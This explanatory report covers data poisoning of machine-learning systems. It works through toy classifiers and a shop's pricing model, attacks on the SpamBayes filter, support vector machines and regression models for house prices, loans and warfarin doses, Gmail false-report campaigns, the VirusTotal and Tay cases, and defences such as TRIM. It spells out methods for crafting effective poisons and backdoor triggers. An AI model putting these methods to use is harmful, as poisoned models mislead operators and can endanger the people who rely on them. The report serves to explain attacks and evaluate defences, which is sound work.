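# Data poisoning: how crafted training examples make machine-learning systems take chosen wrong decisions

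## What data poisoning is and how training makes it possible

Data poisoning is the deliberate corruption of the examples a machine-learning model learns from, so that the finished model errs where an attacker wants it to. An attacker can sometimes do this without access to the developer's computers or the model, by putting altered pictures, e-mails or documents where the developer will later collect them. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) reviews more than 100 papers on the subject, the earliest from computer security in the mid-2000s, and cites industry surveys that ranked poisoning as the largest concern about deploying machine learning. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) attributes this concern partly to the fact that current neural networks learn from so much data, from so many unverified sources, that checking every example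 is impractical.

### Learning from labelled examples

Most research on poisoning deals with supervised learning, in which a developer trains a model on a set of examples, called the training set. Each example pairs an input, such as a photograph, with a label, the answer the model should give, such as "stop sign". The model is a formula with adjustable numbers called parameters, and a large neural network has billions of them. Training adjusts the parameters to make the model's answers match the labels. A number called the loss measures how far the answers are from the labels.

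Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming*, write the usual procedure in one line. Let $f(x,\theta)$ be the model's answer to input $x$ when its parameters have the values $\theta$, and let $\ell$ be the loss. At each step $t$ the procedure takes a small batch $B$ of examples and updates the parameters:

$$\theta_t = \theta_{t-1} - \frac{\alpha}{|B|}\sum_{(x_i,\,y_i)\in B}\nabla_\theta\,\ell\big(f(x_i,\theta_{t-1}),\,y_i\big)$$

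The symbol $\nabla_\theta$ stands for the gradient, the direction in which changing the parameters raises the loss fastest. The minus sign moves the parameters in the opposite direction, and the learning rate $\alpha$ sets the step size. After many such steps, the loss on the training set is low and training stops.

An attacker can exploit this because each example in the batch adds one term to the sum, and that term depends on the example's input and label, not on who supplied it. The model also uses the same parameters for all inputs, so a step that improves its answer on one example also shifts its answers on others, including inputs outside the training set.

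Developers check the trained model on a test set, which consists of examples they held back from training. The model's accuracy is the share of these examples it gets right, called clean accuracy when the test inputs are unaltered. The check covers only the inputs in the test set, which may not include the one an attacker is targeting.

### One added example among six

A classifier small enough to work out by hand shows how little it can take to poison a model. Class A has the training examples 1, 2 and 3, and class B has 7, 8 and 9. The classifier assigns a new value to the class whose mean is nearer. The means are 2 and 8, so the threshold is 5, halfway between them, and the classifier assigns 5.5 to B.

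Suppose an attacker wants the rule to classify 5.5 as A. The value 5.5 is called the target, an input unseen in training that the attacker wants misclassified. The attacker adds one poison, a training example with the value 7 and the label A. This raises the mean of class A to (1 + 2 + 3 + 7) / 4 = 3.25 and moves the threshold to (3.25 + 8) / 2 = 5.625, so 5.5 is now classified as A. The rule still classifies all six clean examples correctly, so testing it on them would not reveal the attack.

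Taking a mean is a simple form of training, since the mean is the number with the lowest sum of squared distances to the examples. Each example pulls the mean towards itself with a force proportional to its distance, so the poison has a large effect because it is far from the other examples. At 3.25, its upward pull of 3.75 balances the downward pulls of 2.25, 1.25 and 0.25 from the three honest examples. The finished rule puts the poison itself, at 7, in class B, despite the different label the attacker gave it.

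A poison with value $v$ and label A puts the threshold at $(38+v)/8$, so the attacker can use any $v$ between 6 and 18 to get the target misclassified without any clean example changing sides. A target at 7.5 would be harder to attack because it needs a $v$ above 22, which moves the threshold past the clean example at 7 and gives the attack away. Difficulty also varies between targets in real models. *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (2025) criticizes reporting only an average success rate because the average hides how large this variation is.

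With more data, each poison has less effect under this rule. If class A had 300 examples with a mean of 2, the attacker would need 76 poisons of value 7 to capture 5.5, or about a fifth of the enlarged class. More data doesn't reliably protect neural networks in the same way, because they have enough parameters to fit odd examples individually. Zhao and colleagues describe an experiment in which networks reached zero error on training sets with completely random labels, though they failed on test data. In *Witches' Brew*, Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020) point out that an attacker under no restrictions could insert the target itself with the wrong label, and ordinary training would teach the network the wrong answer. Much of the research on targeted attacks looks for ways to get the same effect under restrictions that rule out this crude method.

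### What the attacker wants

Zhao and colleagues sort poisoning attacks into three kinds by goal. Indiscriminate poisoning, which they call untargeted, is meant to lower the model's overall accuracy until the model is of little use. Targeted poisoning changes the model's answers on chosen inputs and leaves its other answers nearly unchanged, as with the value 5.5. A backdoor is a learned rule that makes the model give the attacker's chosen answer whenever a trigger is present, such as a small sticker on a road sign, so the attacker doesn't need to decide in advance which inputs to misdirect.

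Whether anyone notices the poisoning depends largely on the attacker's goal. A developer who finds test accuracy ten points lower than expected will look for a cause. Targeted poisoning and backdoors barely change test accuracy, so researchers also report an attack success rate, the share of trials in which the model gives the attacker's chosen answer. A developer who does not know the target or trigger cannot compute this rate directly.

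### What the attacker knows and controls

An attack that works for someone with full access to a laboratory may be useless to an outsider. Researchers therefore state a threat model, a set of assumptions about what the attacker knows and can do, before they report results.

Zhao and colleagues classify attacks as white-box, grey-box or black-box by how much the attacker knows. A white-box attacker knows the training data and the model's design and parameters. Sosnin and colleagues also assume that the attacker can observe the parameters at each step of training. Few real attackers know this much, but the assumption is useful for finding the worst case. Geiping and colleagues work in a grey-box setting, where the attacker knows the design of the victim's network but not its random starting values or the order in which training uses the examples. A black-box attacker has no inside knowledge.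 Cinà and colleagues observe that most black-box poisoning attacks rely on a surrogate model, which the attacker trains in place of the victim's and uses to design poisons, expecting them to work on the victim's model too.

*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026), which concerns the text that language models learn from, describes the weakest attacker in the recent literature. This attacker can publish on the web like anybody else and run the filtering tools that developers have released, but does not know which pages the developer will collect, and so can influence the training set only by chance.

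The main measure of an attacker's control is the budget, which is how much of the training set the attacker can add or alter, given as a count, a share or both. In the example above, the budget was one example in seven. A threat model must also specify what kinds of changes the attacker can make. Sosnin and colleagues consider one attacker who shifts inputs or labels within fixed limits and another who replaces up to $n$ examples with arbitrary ones. If people will check the labels, the attacker may have to use clean-label poisoning, in which every poisoned example carries the label an honest annotator would give it.

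Cinà and colleagues also consider attackers who can tamper with the training procedure as well as the data, such as an outside firm that a customer hires to do all the training. They add that indiscriminate poisoning would make little sense in that case, because the customer would check accuracy on delivery and reject the model.

### Poisoning and attacks on a finished model

People often confuse poisoning with evasion attacks, which exploit a better-known weakness of neural networks. In an evasion attack, the attacker leaves the trained model unchanged and slightly alters an input, for example by changing the pixels of a photograph, until the model misclassifies it. The attacker must therefore control the input when the model is used. Targeted poisoning instead requires access to the training data and leaves the input unaltered. Backdoor attacks require both kinds of access, because someone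 must put a trigger into the training data and later include it in an input.

Geiping and colleagues illustrate the practical difference with a security system that classifies images of luggage. An attacker wants one particular bag to pass as safe and can make small changes to a small part of the training images. The altered images pass a cursory inspection and are labeled correctly. The system performs normally on validation data, so its owner deploys it. When the attacker's bag arrives, the system classifies it as safe, even though the bag itself has not been altered.

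Poisoning can also do wider damage than altering an input, which fools the model only on that input. Because poisoning acts on the learning process, it can influence every parameter of the model and hence every later answer, as Sosnin and colleagues note. Deleting the poison from the training set does not repair a model that has already learned from it.

### The two-level problem

To design a good poison, the attacker has to foresee what training will make of it. Researchers express this as an optimisation problem with a second one inside it. Write $C$ for the clean examples, $P$ for the poisons and $\mathcal{A}$ for the set of poisons that the threat model permits. The victim solves the inner problem by training on everything together:

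$$\theta(P) = \arg\min_{\theta}\sum_{(x,\,y)\,\in\, C\cup P}\ell\big(f(x,\theta),\,y\big)$$

For a target $x_t$ and a wrong label $y_{\text{adv}}$ of the attacker's choosing, the outer problem is then

$$\min_{P\,\in\,\mathcal{A}}\;\ell\big(f(x_t,\theta(P)),\,y_{\text{adv}}\big)$$

The attacker chooses the data, the victim picks the parameters with the lowest training loss on those data, and the attacker's loss is measured on the resulting model. Huang, Geiping and colleagues (2020) state the problem in this form for a single target image in *MetaPoison*. For other goals, only the attacker's loss changes. In indiscriminate poisoning, the attacker maximises the model's loss on clean examples, and for a backdoor, the attacker's loss is measured on inputs that carry the trigger.

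This problem was easy to solve for the six-number classifier. Its inner level is a pair of averages, which gave the formula $(38+v)/8$, and one line of algebra then solved the outer level. A deep network has no such formula. To learn how a small change to a poison would alter the final answer on the target, the attacker would have to trace its effect through every step of the victim's training. Huang and colleagues put this at roughly 100,000 steps in their experiments on small photographs, and numerical errors accumulate along the way. The attacker also cannot know the random starting values or the order of the batches, so a poison tuned perfectly to one training run may fail in the next. Huang and colleagues therefore look only two steps ahead and average over 24 partly trained networks, so that the poisons do not depend on any one of them.

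Exact answers are hard to find even for far simpler models. Costa, Pinheiro and Schmidt (2026), in *A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression*, studied a classifier that turns a weighted sum of the input's features into a probability. The version they used has exactly one best set of weights for any training set, which removes much of the uncertainty an attacker faces with deep networks. On eight datasets, they added poisoned examples equal to 5 to 20 per cent of the clean training set and ran four exact methods for an hour each. None of the 128 runs produced a proof that the attack found was the strongest possible. On the biopsy data, with 10 per cent poison, the tightest bound still allowed for an attack causing about 70 per cent more loss than the best one known.

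Sosnin and colleagues obtained proofs, but only for models with a single linear layer and training sets of 80 to 320 examples. On one set of 100 examples, where the attacker could change only labels, an hour of computation was enough only when the attacker was limited to five labels or fewer.

An approximate solution is often good enough for an attacker. Costa and colleagues found damaging attacks by local search, which took less than a second on average for seven of the eight datasets. On data about counterfeit banknotes, a budget of 5 per cent reduced the classifier's accuracy by 13 percentage points and a budget of 20 per cent reduced it by 29, although on the biopsy data 5 per cent reduced it by little more than one point. The difficulty of finding an exact solution is a bigger problem for the defender. A better attack may exist even when known attacks fail against a model, and nobody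 can compute the worst case for networks of realistic size to find out.

### Crafted poison and accidental errors

Training sets contain wrong labels even without an attacker, and models usually cope. One likely reason is that random mistakes go in both directions and can cancel out, whereas an attacker chooses errors that don't. In the small classifier, the poison was a 7 labeled A, a mistake an honest annotator could also make. But if someone also labeled a 3 as B, the mean of B would drop to 6.75, the threshold would return to exactly 5, and the target would be classified as B again.

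Cinà and colleagues report that flipping labels at random can do far less harm than flipping well-chosen ones, though finding the most harmful set of labels to flip is again computationally intractable. Khan and Abusager (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, compared random errors with a crafted attack. They trained three older kinds of classifier on 8,000 images of handwritten digits and, separately, on 8,000 images of clothing. In one series, they gave 5, 10 or 20 per cent of the images a random wrong label. In the other, they put a small white square in the corner of the same share of images and relabelled all of these as one fixed class.

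For logistic regression on the digits, random errors at 5 per cent lowered accuracy from 90.1 to 87.7 per cent. The backdoor at the same rate left accuracy at 90.1 per cent, and 98.6 per cent of test images with the white square were classified as the attacker's class. Both training sets held about the same number of wrong labels, but in the second, the wrong labels all gave the attacker's class to images with the white square. The classifier could therefore learn a rule linking the square to that class without losing accuracy on ordinary digits.

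Their random forest, a classifier that combines the votes of many decision trees, lost less than one point of accuracy to random errors at every error rate on both datasets. It resisted the backdoor no better than the other models did, and the attack succeeded every time on the digits. These experiments were small and used a single random seed, so differences of a few tenths of a point mean little. The poisoned examples were also easy to spot, since each had a plain white square and a false label. Still, the gap between the random-error and backdoor results is far too wide to be due to chance, so a model's tolerance of careless labelling is poor evidence that it would resist a deliberate attack.

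## Spam filters, malware scanners and chatbots that learn from their users

*Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014) points out that classifiers are natural targets for poisoning if they keep learning while in use or if operators retrain them on data gathered in use. Spam filters are an early and well-documented example. Spammers keep changing their wording, so operators have to retrain the filters on recent mail, much of which is written by spammers.

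### How word counts become a spam score

Nelson, Barreno and colleagues (2008), in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, attacked SpamBayes, a free filter with more than 700,000 downloads at the time. SpamBayes learns from e-mails labelled as spam or as legitimate. For each word $w$, it computes a raw score from how common the word is in each kind of mail:

$$P(w)=\frac{p_S(w)}{p_S(w)+p_H(w)}$$

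Here $p_S(w)$ is the share of spam e-mails in the training set that contain the word, and $p_H(w)$ is the same share for legitimate e-mails. A word found only in spam scores 1, and a word found only in legitimate mail scores 0. One or two sightings are weak evidence, so the filter pulls the score of a rare word towards a starting value $x$:

$$f(w)=\frac{s\,x+N(w)\,P(w)}{s+N(w)}$$

$N(w)$ is the number of training e-mails containing the word, and $s$ sets how strongly the starting value counts. To judge a new message, SpamBayes takes up to 150 of its words, those with scores furthest from 0.5, and ignores any word scoring between 0.4 and 0.6. It combines the remaining $n$ scores with a statistical test devised by Ronald Fisher:

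$$I=\frac{1+H-S}{2},\qquad H=1-\chi^2_{2n}\Big(-2\sum_w \ln f(w)\Big)$$

The function $\chi^2_{2n}$ is the cumulative chi-square distribution with $2n$ degrees of freedom. $S$ uses the same formula with $1-f(w)$ in place of $f(w)$. High word scores push $I$ towards 1 and low ones push it towards 0. By default, SpamBayes treats a message as legitimate if $I$ is at most 0.15, as spam if $I$ is above 0.9, and as "unsure" in between.

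Suppose a company trains its filter on 1,000 legitimate and 1,000 spam e-mails, with $s=1$ and $x=0.5$. An attacker sends the company 20 e-mails that each contain the words "meeting", "turbine" and "Halvorsen", the name of a new supplier. The company adds all 20 to its training set as spam, so the attacker's e-mails make up just under 1 per cent of the set.

| Word | Legitimate e-mails with the word | Spam with the word before the attack | Score before | Score after |
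|---|---|---|---|---|
| meeting | 400 | 20 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| turbine | 5 | 0 | 0.08 | 0.79 |
| Halvorsen | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.98 |

A genuine message in which only these words count scores 0.70 instead of 0.02, and the filter marks it "unsure". Two more unfamiliar names, present in both the attack e-mails and the message, would raise the score to 0.93 and send the message to the spam folder. The common word's score hardly changes because 400 legitimate e-mails outweigh the 20 new ones. For a rare or new word, the filter has little or no untainted data to offset the attack e-mails.

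### Blocking most mail, or one message

Nelson and colleagues assumed that the attacker could write the body of an e-mail but not its headers, and that the victim would always train on attack e-mails as spam. That label is correct, so this is clean-label poisoning, and a check for wrong labels would not detect it. The attacker might be a spammer who wants the victim to give up on the filter, or a company that wants a competitor's bid to go unread.

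With this filter, adding a word to an attack e-mail doesn't change the score of any other word, and raising a word's score never lowers the score of a message, so extra words never hurt the attacker. The best attack for someone who knows nothing about the victim's mail is therefore to include every word they can, which is called the dictionary attack. An attacker who expects the victim to receive a particular message needs only the words likely to appear in it, which is called the focused attack.

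For the dictionary attack, Nelson and colleagues trained SpamBayes on 10,000 e-mails, half of them spam, from a public collection based on mail from the energy company Enron. They then added 101 attack e-mails, about 1 per cent of the training set. When each attack e-mail contained the 90,000 most frequent words from Usenet discussion groups, the filter misclassified 36 per cent of legitimate mail. An English dictionary of 98,568 words did less damage because it lacked the slang and misspellings found in real e-mails.

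Measured in words, the attacker supplied far more than 1 per cent of the mail. At 2 per cent of messages, the Usenet attack contained 6.4 times as many words as all the original mail, so at 1 per cent it would have contained roughly three times as many. An operator who looked at message length would notice e-mails of this size at once.

To test the focused attack, a form of targeted poisoning, the researchers picked 20 legitimate e-mails as targets and trained the filter on 5,000 others. They added 300 attack e-mails, which is 6 per cent of 5,000, although the paper gives the share as 16 per cent. When the attacker could guess only 30 per cent of a target's words, the filter changed its verdict on 60 per cent of the targets. With 100 attack e-mails and half the words guessed, it misclassified 32 per cent. These percentages are rough because there were only 20 targets, but they show that the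 attacker doesn't need to have seen the message.

Nelson and colleagues also tested a defence called Reject On Negative Impact. It trains a small filter with and without each candidate e-mail and discards the e-mail if including it lowers accuracy on other mail too much. In a preliminary test, it caught every dictionary attack e-mail and rejected none of 120 ordinary spam messages. It could not distinguish focused attack e-mails from ordinary spam, because they affect how the filter classifies a future message that is not in the test mail. Another defence adjusted the filter's two thresholds to fit the data. This kept legitimate mail out of the spam folder, but almost all spam was marked "unsure" even when the attacker controlled only 1 per cent of the training set.

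### Moving one point to shift a boundary

Word scores in SpamBayes add up in a simple way, so an attacker can find effective poisoning examples by reasoning alone, which isn't possible with most classifiers. In *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012) found them by following a gradient, and researchers usually count this as the first gradient-based poisoning attack. They wrote that earlier work on calculating poisoning examples had dealt only with simple anomaly detectors.

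A support vector machine separates two classes with a boundary that leaves as wide a gap as possible on either side. Only the training examples at the edge of the gap, inside it or on the wrong side have any influence on where the boundary lies. Biggio and colleagues added one poison $x_c$ with a fixed label and looked for the position that would do the most damage to accuracy in general. Since the attacker doesn't have the victim's future inputs, they measured the damage on a separate validation set of $m$ examples:

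$$\max_{x_c}\;\sum_{k=1}^{m}\max\big(0,\;1-y_k\,f_{x_c}(x_k)\big)$$

The label $y_k$ is $+1$ or $-1$, and $f_{x_c}$ is the classifier trained with the poison included. Each term is zero when the example is on the correct side of the decision boundary by a sufficient margin, and grows as the example moves towards the wrong side and then further into it.

This is the two-level problem again, because every change to the poison changes the trained classifier. Biggio and colleagues used the fact that the solution of a support vector machine satisfies a known set of equations. As long as no training example changes its role (at the edge of the gap, beyond the edge, or without influence), a small change to the poison shifts the solution smoothly, and linear algebra gives the size of the shift. The attacker can therefore compute how changing each pixel of the poison would affect the validation loss,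 without retraining for each pixel. The attacker then changes the poison slightly in the direction that raises the loss fastest, updates the classifier, and repeats until the loss barely increases.

They tested the method on pairs of handwritten digits, such as 7 against 1, with 100 training images and 500 validation images. The starting poison was an image of one digit with the label of the other. The search gradually changed the image to look more like the digit named by its label, so that the lower part of a 7 straightened until it resembled a 1. In the runs they present, adding one poison image to the 100 training images raised the error from between 2 and 5 per cent to between 15 and 20 per cent. The mislabelled starting image raised the error much less, so most of the increase came from the search.

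Adding more poisoned examples raised the error further on average, but results varied widely between runs, which Biggio and colleagues attributed to the small datasets. They also assumed that the attacker had the victim's exact training data. They called this generally unrealistic and suggested that a real attacker could use a similar dataset instead. A hundred images was a tiny training set even in 2012, so little can be inferred about commercial systems from the size of the effect. Gradient-based attacks on neural networks still use the same approach, with rougher estimates of how training will respond.

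### False reports to Gmail

In these experiments, researchers controlled both the attack and the training. To show that a deployed system was successfully poisoned, an outsider has to establish that somebody deliberately altered the data, that the operator trained a model on it, and that the model changed as a result. The first two are enough to show an attempt.

Gmail users can report a message as spam or mark one in the spam folder as "Not Spam". *The War Against Spam*, written in about 2007 by the Google engineers Taylor, Fingal and Aberdeen, explains that Gmail used these reports to update a running reputation score for each sender and to train a system that inferred new filtering rules. Both relied heavily on user reports, yet many users reported rarely or never. A group that clicked thousands of times could therefore supply a large share of the labels unless Google limited the weight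 of its reports.

In *Attacks against machine learning*, Bursztein (2018) wrote that some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly reported huge numbers of spam e-mails as "Not Spam" to mislead the Gmail filter. He counted at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018. A false report changes an e-mail's label, so the spammers did not need to change the e-mail itself. Nelson and colleagues had left this kind of attack out of their experiments, but they expected that an attacker who could get e-mails into the training data as legitimate could do more, including placing spam in the inbox.

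Bursztein led Google's anti-abuse research team, so his account is good evidence that the attempts took place. They count as attempted poisoning because the spammers tried to feed false labels to a filter that learns from reports. He does not say whether Google trained on the reports from these four campaigns or whether any of them changed the filter's decisions.

To counter such attempts, he advises other operators to limit how many examples each user can contribute, or to give less weight to people who report a lot. He also recommends running the new classifier beside the old one on the same traffic before launch, and testing it on a fixed collection of known attacks and normal content. A fixed collection will reveal a general shift towards letting spam through, but it could easily miss a change that affects only one sender or message, much as Reject On Negative Impact missed the focused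 attack.

Bursztein also uses the term data poisoning for abuse of feedback in general. His example is a group from the message board 4chan that left thousands of one-star ratings in 2017 to push down the CNN app in the Apple and Google app stores. False ratings can distort a ranking by lowering an average, without any machine learning. In this report, false ratings and false demand meant to move a price count as data poisoning only if someone trains a model on them.

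### Mutant files on VirusTotal

VirusTotal is a website that runs uploaded files through many antivirus products and shares the files with security companies. Anybody can upload a file, so companies that train malware detectors on the shared samples are exposed to poisoning in much the same way as spam filters. MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, lists a 2020 case as training-data poisoning in *ATLAS* (2020), its public catalogue of attacks on AI systems.

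According to the entry, researchers at the security company McAfee noticed an unusual rise in reports of one family of ransomware, software that locks a victim's files and demands payment. Somebody had uploaded many samples in a short time. The samples had identical compile times, and their code was 74 to 98 per cent similar. The researchers concluded that an unknown person had run one real sample through metame, a program that rewrites code automatically, to generate "mutant" versions. Most of the mutants would not run, but several antivirus vendors began to classify them as the ransomware.

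The evidence in MITRE's entry doesn't establish its conclusion that the mutants poisoned the dataset from which models learn to recognise this family. A scanner using a rule or model that existed before the upload can label a broken copy as ransomware because it resembles the original. To establish poisoning, the vendors would have to show that they trained on the mutants. To establish damage, they would also have to show that their scanners then made new mistakes on other files. The entry names no vendor or model, gives no error rates and lists no references.

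The uploader's purpose is also unknown. A flood of useless files under one label could teach a detector to treat harmless features as signs of ransomware, which would resemble the dictionary attack on SpamBayes. The uploader could equally have been testing which changes the scanners would notice, in preparation for evading them. Somebody clearly added crafted files to a shared source of training data, so the case is a plausible poisoning attempt, but there is no public evidence that a model learned anything wrong from it.

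### Tay

Microsoft released the chatbot Tay on Twitter on 23 March 2016 for users in the United States aged 18 to 24. Users got it to post racist and abusive messages, and Microsoft suspended the account within 16 hours, after more than 96,000 tweets, according to an encyclopedia article that the AI Incident Database reproduces. In its apology, also in the database, Microsoft blamed "a coordinated attack by a subset of people" who had "exploited a vulnerability in Tay".

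Tay has since become a standard example of data poisoning, but much of its bad behaviour may not have involved learning. Tay had a "repeat after me" function, which let users make it say offensive sentences without any training. The case counts as poisoning if Tay also learned from those sentences and later used them with other people. According to MITRE, Tay used its conversations as training data, abusive users skewed that data, and Tay then repeated their language unprompted to innocent users.

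The Next Web (2016) reported that Microsoft did not elaborate on what the vulnerability was. PCWorld likewise noted that Peter Lee, the Microsoft executive who signed the apology, had not said how the attack worked. It presented the idea that Tay learned the phrases it repeated as something many people believed, whereas MITRE's account states it as fact.

Microsoft's statements give some support to the idea that Tay learned from its users. The company said on Tay's website that "the more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets", according to International Business Times. In its apology, Microsoft also said it expected the AI to improve through wider interaction. Neither statement shows that Tay retrained itself during the 16 hours it was online, since engineers could have planned to use the conversations later. A chatbot can also store and reuse phrases from users without changing its model.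 Users deliberately attacked Tay through the messages they sent it, and the attack probably involved some poisoning, but only a record of what Tay trained on, and when, could confirm that.

### Claims since 2025

Few cases of poisoning in deployed systems have been publicly confirmed. The July 2026 release of ATLAS rates training-data poisoning as "realized", meaning that attackers have used it in practice, and lists the VirusTotal and Tay cases among the incidents. Neither case includes a comparison of a model before and after the attack. Some artists openly alter their pictures to spoil models trained on scraped images, which shows that people are willing to try poisoning but not that it has changed any particular model.

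In 2025 the security company Trend Micro announced that it had submitted a case to ATLAS "based on a real-world data poisoning attack" on a cloud-hosted AI model. It is unclear from this wording whether the case describes the attack itself or a reconstruction, and Trend Micro sells protection against such attacks. Without independent confirmation, the announcement is weak evidence that a poisoning attack succeeded.

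The shortage of confirmed cases doesn't show that attacks are rare. The most direct way to prove an attack is to train the same model with and without the suspect examples and compare the two, but usually only the operator has the data to do this. Operators who find a successful attack may prefer to repair the model quietly, and they may never notice an attack that causes a wrong decision on only a single target.

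## Prices set from learned demand

Like a spam filter, a pricing system that learns from past sales gets its training examples from the public. A spam filter picks a class, but the pricing model predicts a number, such as next week's sales, which is called regression. A poisoned pricing model can appear to work normally and still lose the seller a little money on every sale.

### Ten false records in a shop's sales history

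Suppose a shop has 100 weekly records for one product. In 25 of the weeks it charged 2 and sold 80 units, in 25 it charged 4 and sold 60, in 25 it charged 6 and sold 40, and in 25 it charged 8 and sold 20. The price is the input of each training example and the number sold is the label. To estimate demand at other prices, the shop fits a straight line $a-bp$, choosing the $a$ and $b$ with the smallest total squared error:

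$$\min_{a,\,b}\;\sum_i\big(q_i-(a-b\,p_i)\big)^2$$

Here $p_i$ and $q_i$ are the price and the sales in record $i$. The fitted line is $100-10p$. Predicted revenue is the price times the predicted sales, $p\,(a-bp)$, which peaks at $p=a/(2b)$. The shop therefore charges 5, sells 50 units a week and takes in 250.

An attacker now adds ten false records, each with a price of 8 and sales of 100. They make up 9 per cent of the enlarged training set. The fitted line flattens to $87.5-6.25p$, so customers appear to care less about price than they do, and the best price on that line is 7. The shop expects to sell about 44 units a week for 306, but its real customers buy only 30, and revenue falls to 210.

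The effect of false records depends as much on their price as on how far they misstate sales. If the attacker exaggerated sales by the same 80 units at a price of 5, the shop's price would rise only to 5.36. An exaggerated record at the average price raises the whole line, while one at an extreme price also tilts it. Understating sales can also raise the shop's price. Ten records of no sales at a price of 2 would raise it to 6, because they flatten the line as well as lowering it. Ten such records at a price of 8 would lower it, but only to 4.71, because real sales there are 20 and reported sales cannot fall below zero.

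The ten records of 100 sales would be easy to spot beside real weeks with 20. A more careful attacker would exaggerate less and get less for it:

| Sales in each of the ten false records at price 8 | Excess over real sales | Price the shop then charges | Real weekly revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 5.00 | 250 |
| 40 | 20 | 5.34 | 249 |
| 60 | 40 | 5.77 | 244 |
| 80 | 60 | 6.30 | 233 |
| 100 | 80 | 7.00 | 210 |

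In a real shop, sales vary from week to week, so a false record of 40 sales could pass for a good week. An attack using records of 40 costs the shop about half of one per cent of its revenue. The loss at price $p$ is $10(p-5)^2$, so it is tiny near the best price of 5 but grows quickly further away. The attacker could compensate for using less extreme records by adding more of them, but moving the price to 7 would take 250 false records of 40 sales if the shop had 100 genuine records.

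Cost is another obstacle if the attacker has to buy the goods to create the false demand. Buying 80 extra units a week for ten weeks at a price of 8 costs 6,400, and the shop would have to charge the wrong price for 160 weeks to lose as much. The attack makes more sense for someone who can add false records to the data without paying.

### House prices, loans and drug doses

In *Manipulating Machine Learning* (2018), Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues tested this kind of attack on real data. Their models were all linear, like the shop's line, but had up to 275 inputs instead of one. They used ordinary least squares and three variants that penalise large weights, of which ridge regression and LASSO are the most popular.

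One dataset held 1,460 house sales, and the model predicted the sale price from features such as floor area, number of rooms and location. A second held loans from the lending platform Lending Club, and the model predicted the interest rate. The third held records of 5,700 patients taking the blood thinner warfarin, and the model predicted each patient's dose. The researchers took 1,400 records from each dataset and used a third of them for training. They then added poisoned examples at rates from 4 to 20 per cent, or about a hundred examples at the highest rate.

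The attack was indiscriminate and followed the gradient method that Biggio and colleagues used against support vector machines, except that the search could adjust each poison's label as well as its features. This was possible because a price, unlike a class label, can take any value in its range. The researchers also started each label at the end of the range farther from its true value.

The researchers measured damage by the mean squared error on clean test data. The worst attack in any experiment raised it to 155.7 times its original value. On the house prices, with LASSO and 20 per cent poison, the new attack produced an error of 0.369, compared with 0.054 for an older method adapted from attacks on classifiers. They had rescaled prices to run from 0 to 1, so an error of 0.369 means that a typical prediction was off by about 60 per cent of the price range. The new attack did as much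 damage at 12 per cent poison as at 20.

On the loan data, the same comparison gave 0.027 and 0.038. A straight line fitted the clean loans poorly, and Jagielski and colleagues suggest that poisons have less effect on such data because the genuine examples already lie far from the line.

The warfarin figures are easier to interpret. With LASSO, the predicted dose for half of the patients changed by 139 per cent or more at 20 per cent poison, and by 75 per cent at 8 per cent poison. These are changes in a model's output on stored records, and a doctor or a test on clean data would catch many of them. To move prices without being noticed, an attacker would need a subtler, targeted attack. Jagielski and colleagues note that their method also covers targeted attacks, but they did not test any.

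An attacker without the model's training data could usually do about as much damage as one who had it, by designing poisons on a substitute dataset. The exception was the house-price data, where the substitute attack did half as much damage to ridge regression and 78 per cent more to LASSO. The researchers also built a simpler attack, which draws random points with the same averages and correlations as the real data, then pushes each feature and the label to an end of its range. It was usually somewhat weaker than the full search, but on the house data it ran in about a tenth of a second, while the full search took more than five minutes.

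### Trimmed regression

Most of the long-standing statistical methods for fitting lines to data with errors did badly on the house prices with ridge regression, where the attack raised the error 60-fold. Huber regression, which gives large errors less weight, ended with an error more than three times that of the undefended model. Reject On Negative Impact, the defence from the SpamBayes study, also raised the error slightly. RANSAC, which fits many random subsets and looks for one with few outliers, helped a great deal but still left the error at 4.66 times the clean value. These methods look for points that are unusual or that individually have a large effect, and the poisoned points fit neither description.

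Jagielski and colleagues therefore proposed a defence they call TRIM. The seller has $N$ records and assumes that $p$ of them are poisons, which leaves $n=N-p$ genuine ones. TRIM looks for the $n$ records that a single line fits best:

1. Pick $n$ records at random and fit the model to them.
2. Measure how far every one of the $N$ records is from the fitted model.
3. Keep the $n$ records with the smallest errors and fit the model again to those alone.
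4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the error on the kept records stops falling.

In the shop's case, $N$ is 110 and $p$ is 10. The first fitted line predicts sales of between 20 and about 42 at a price of 8, depending on which ten records the first draw leaves out. The false records, with sales of 100, are further from the line than any genuine record. TRIM drops all ten, the second fit gives $100-10p$, where $p$ is now the price, and the shop's price goes back to 5.

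In the experiments on ridge regression and LASSO, TRIM kept the error within 1 per cent of the error of a model trained on clean data. For LASSO on the house prices, the error was even 6 per cent lower than the clean model's, perhaps because TRIM also discarded some unusual houses. TRIM took an average of 0.02 seconds on that dataset.

There is also a proof, which makes no assumption about how the attacker chose the poisons. Let $\alpha=p/n$ be the ratio of poisons to genuine examples. If $\hat\theta$ is the best trimmed model and $\theta^*$ the model trained on the clean data $D$ alone, then for some subset $D'$ containing a share $1-\alpha$ of the clean examples,

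$$\mathrm{MSE}(D',\hat\theta)\;\le\;\frac{1}{1-\alpha}\,\mathcal{L}(D,\theta^*)$$

At $\alpha=0.2$, the error on four fifths of the clean examples is at most 1.25 times the original loss. This guarantee leaves out the remaining fifth, which could include the customers an attacker cares about. It also applies only to the best possible choice of $n$ records, and TRIM can return a worse one.

In practice, the seller has to guess $p$, which is the harder problem. *Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses* (2020) tested TRIM with wrong guesses and found that the error rises if the guess is too low, because poisoned records stay in, or too high, because genuine records that carry information are thrown out. If the shop assumed five false records instead of ten, five would stay in and the price would be 5.89.

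TRIM also keeps any poison that lies close to the genuine data. Jagielski and colleagues accept this trade-off, shown in the table above, because such poison does little harm. Their argument is fair for average error but weaker for prices, since a seller with a large turnover might care about half of one per cent. Attacks have also improved, and *With Great Dispersion Comes Greater Resilience* (2020) reports one on linear regression that does more damage than earlier ones.

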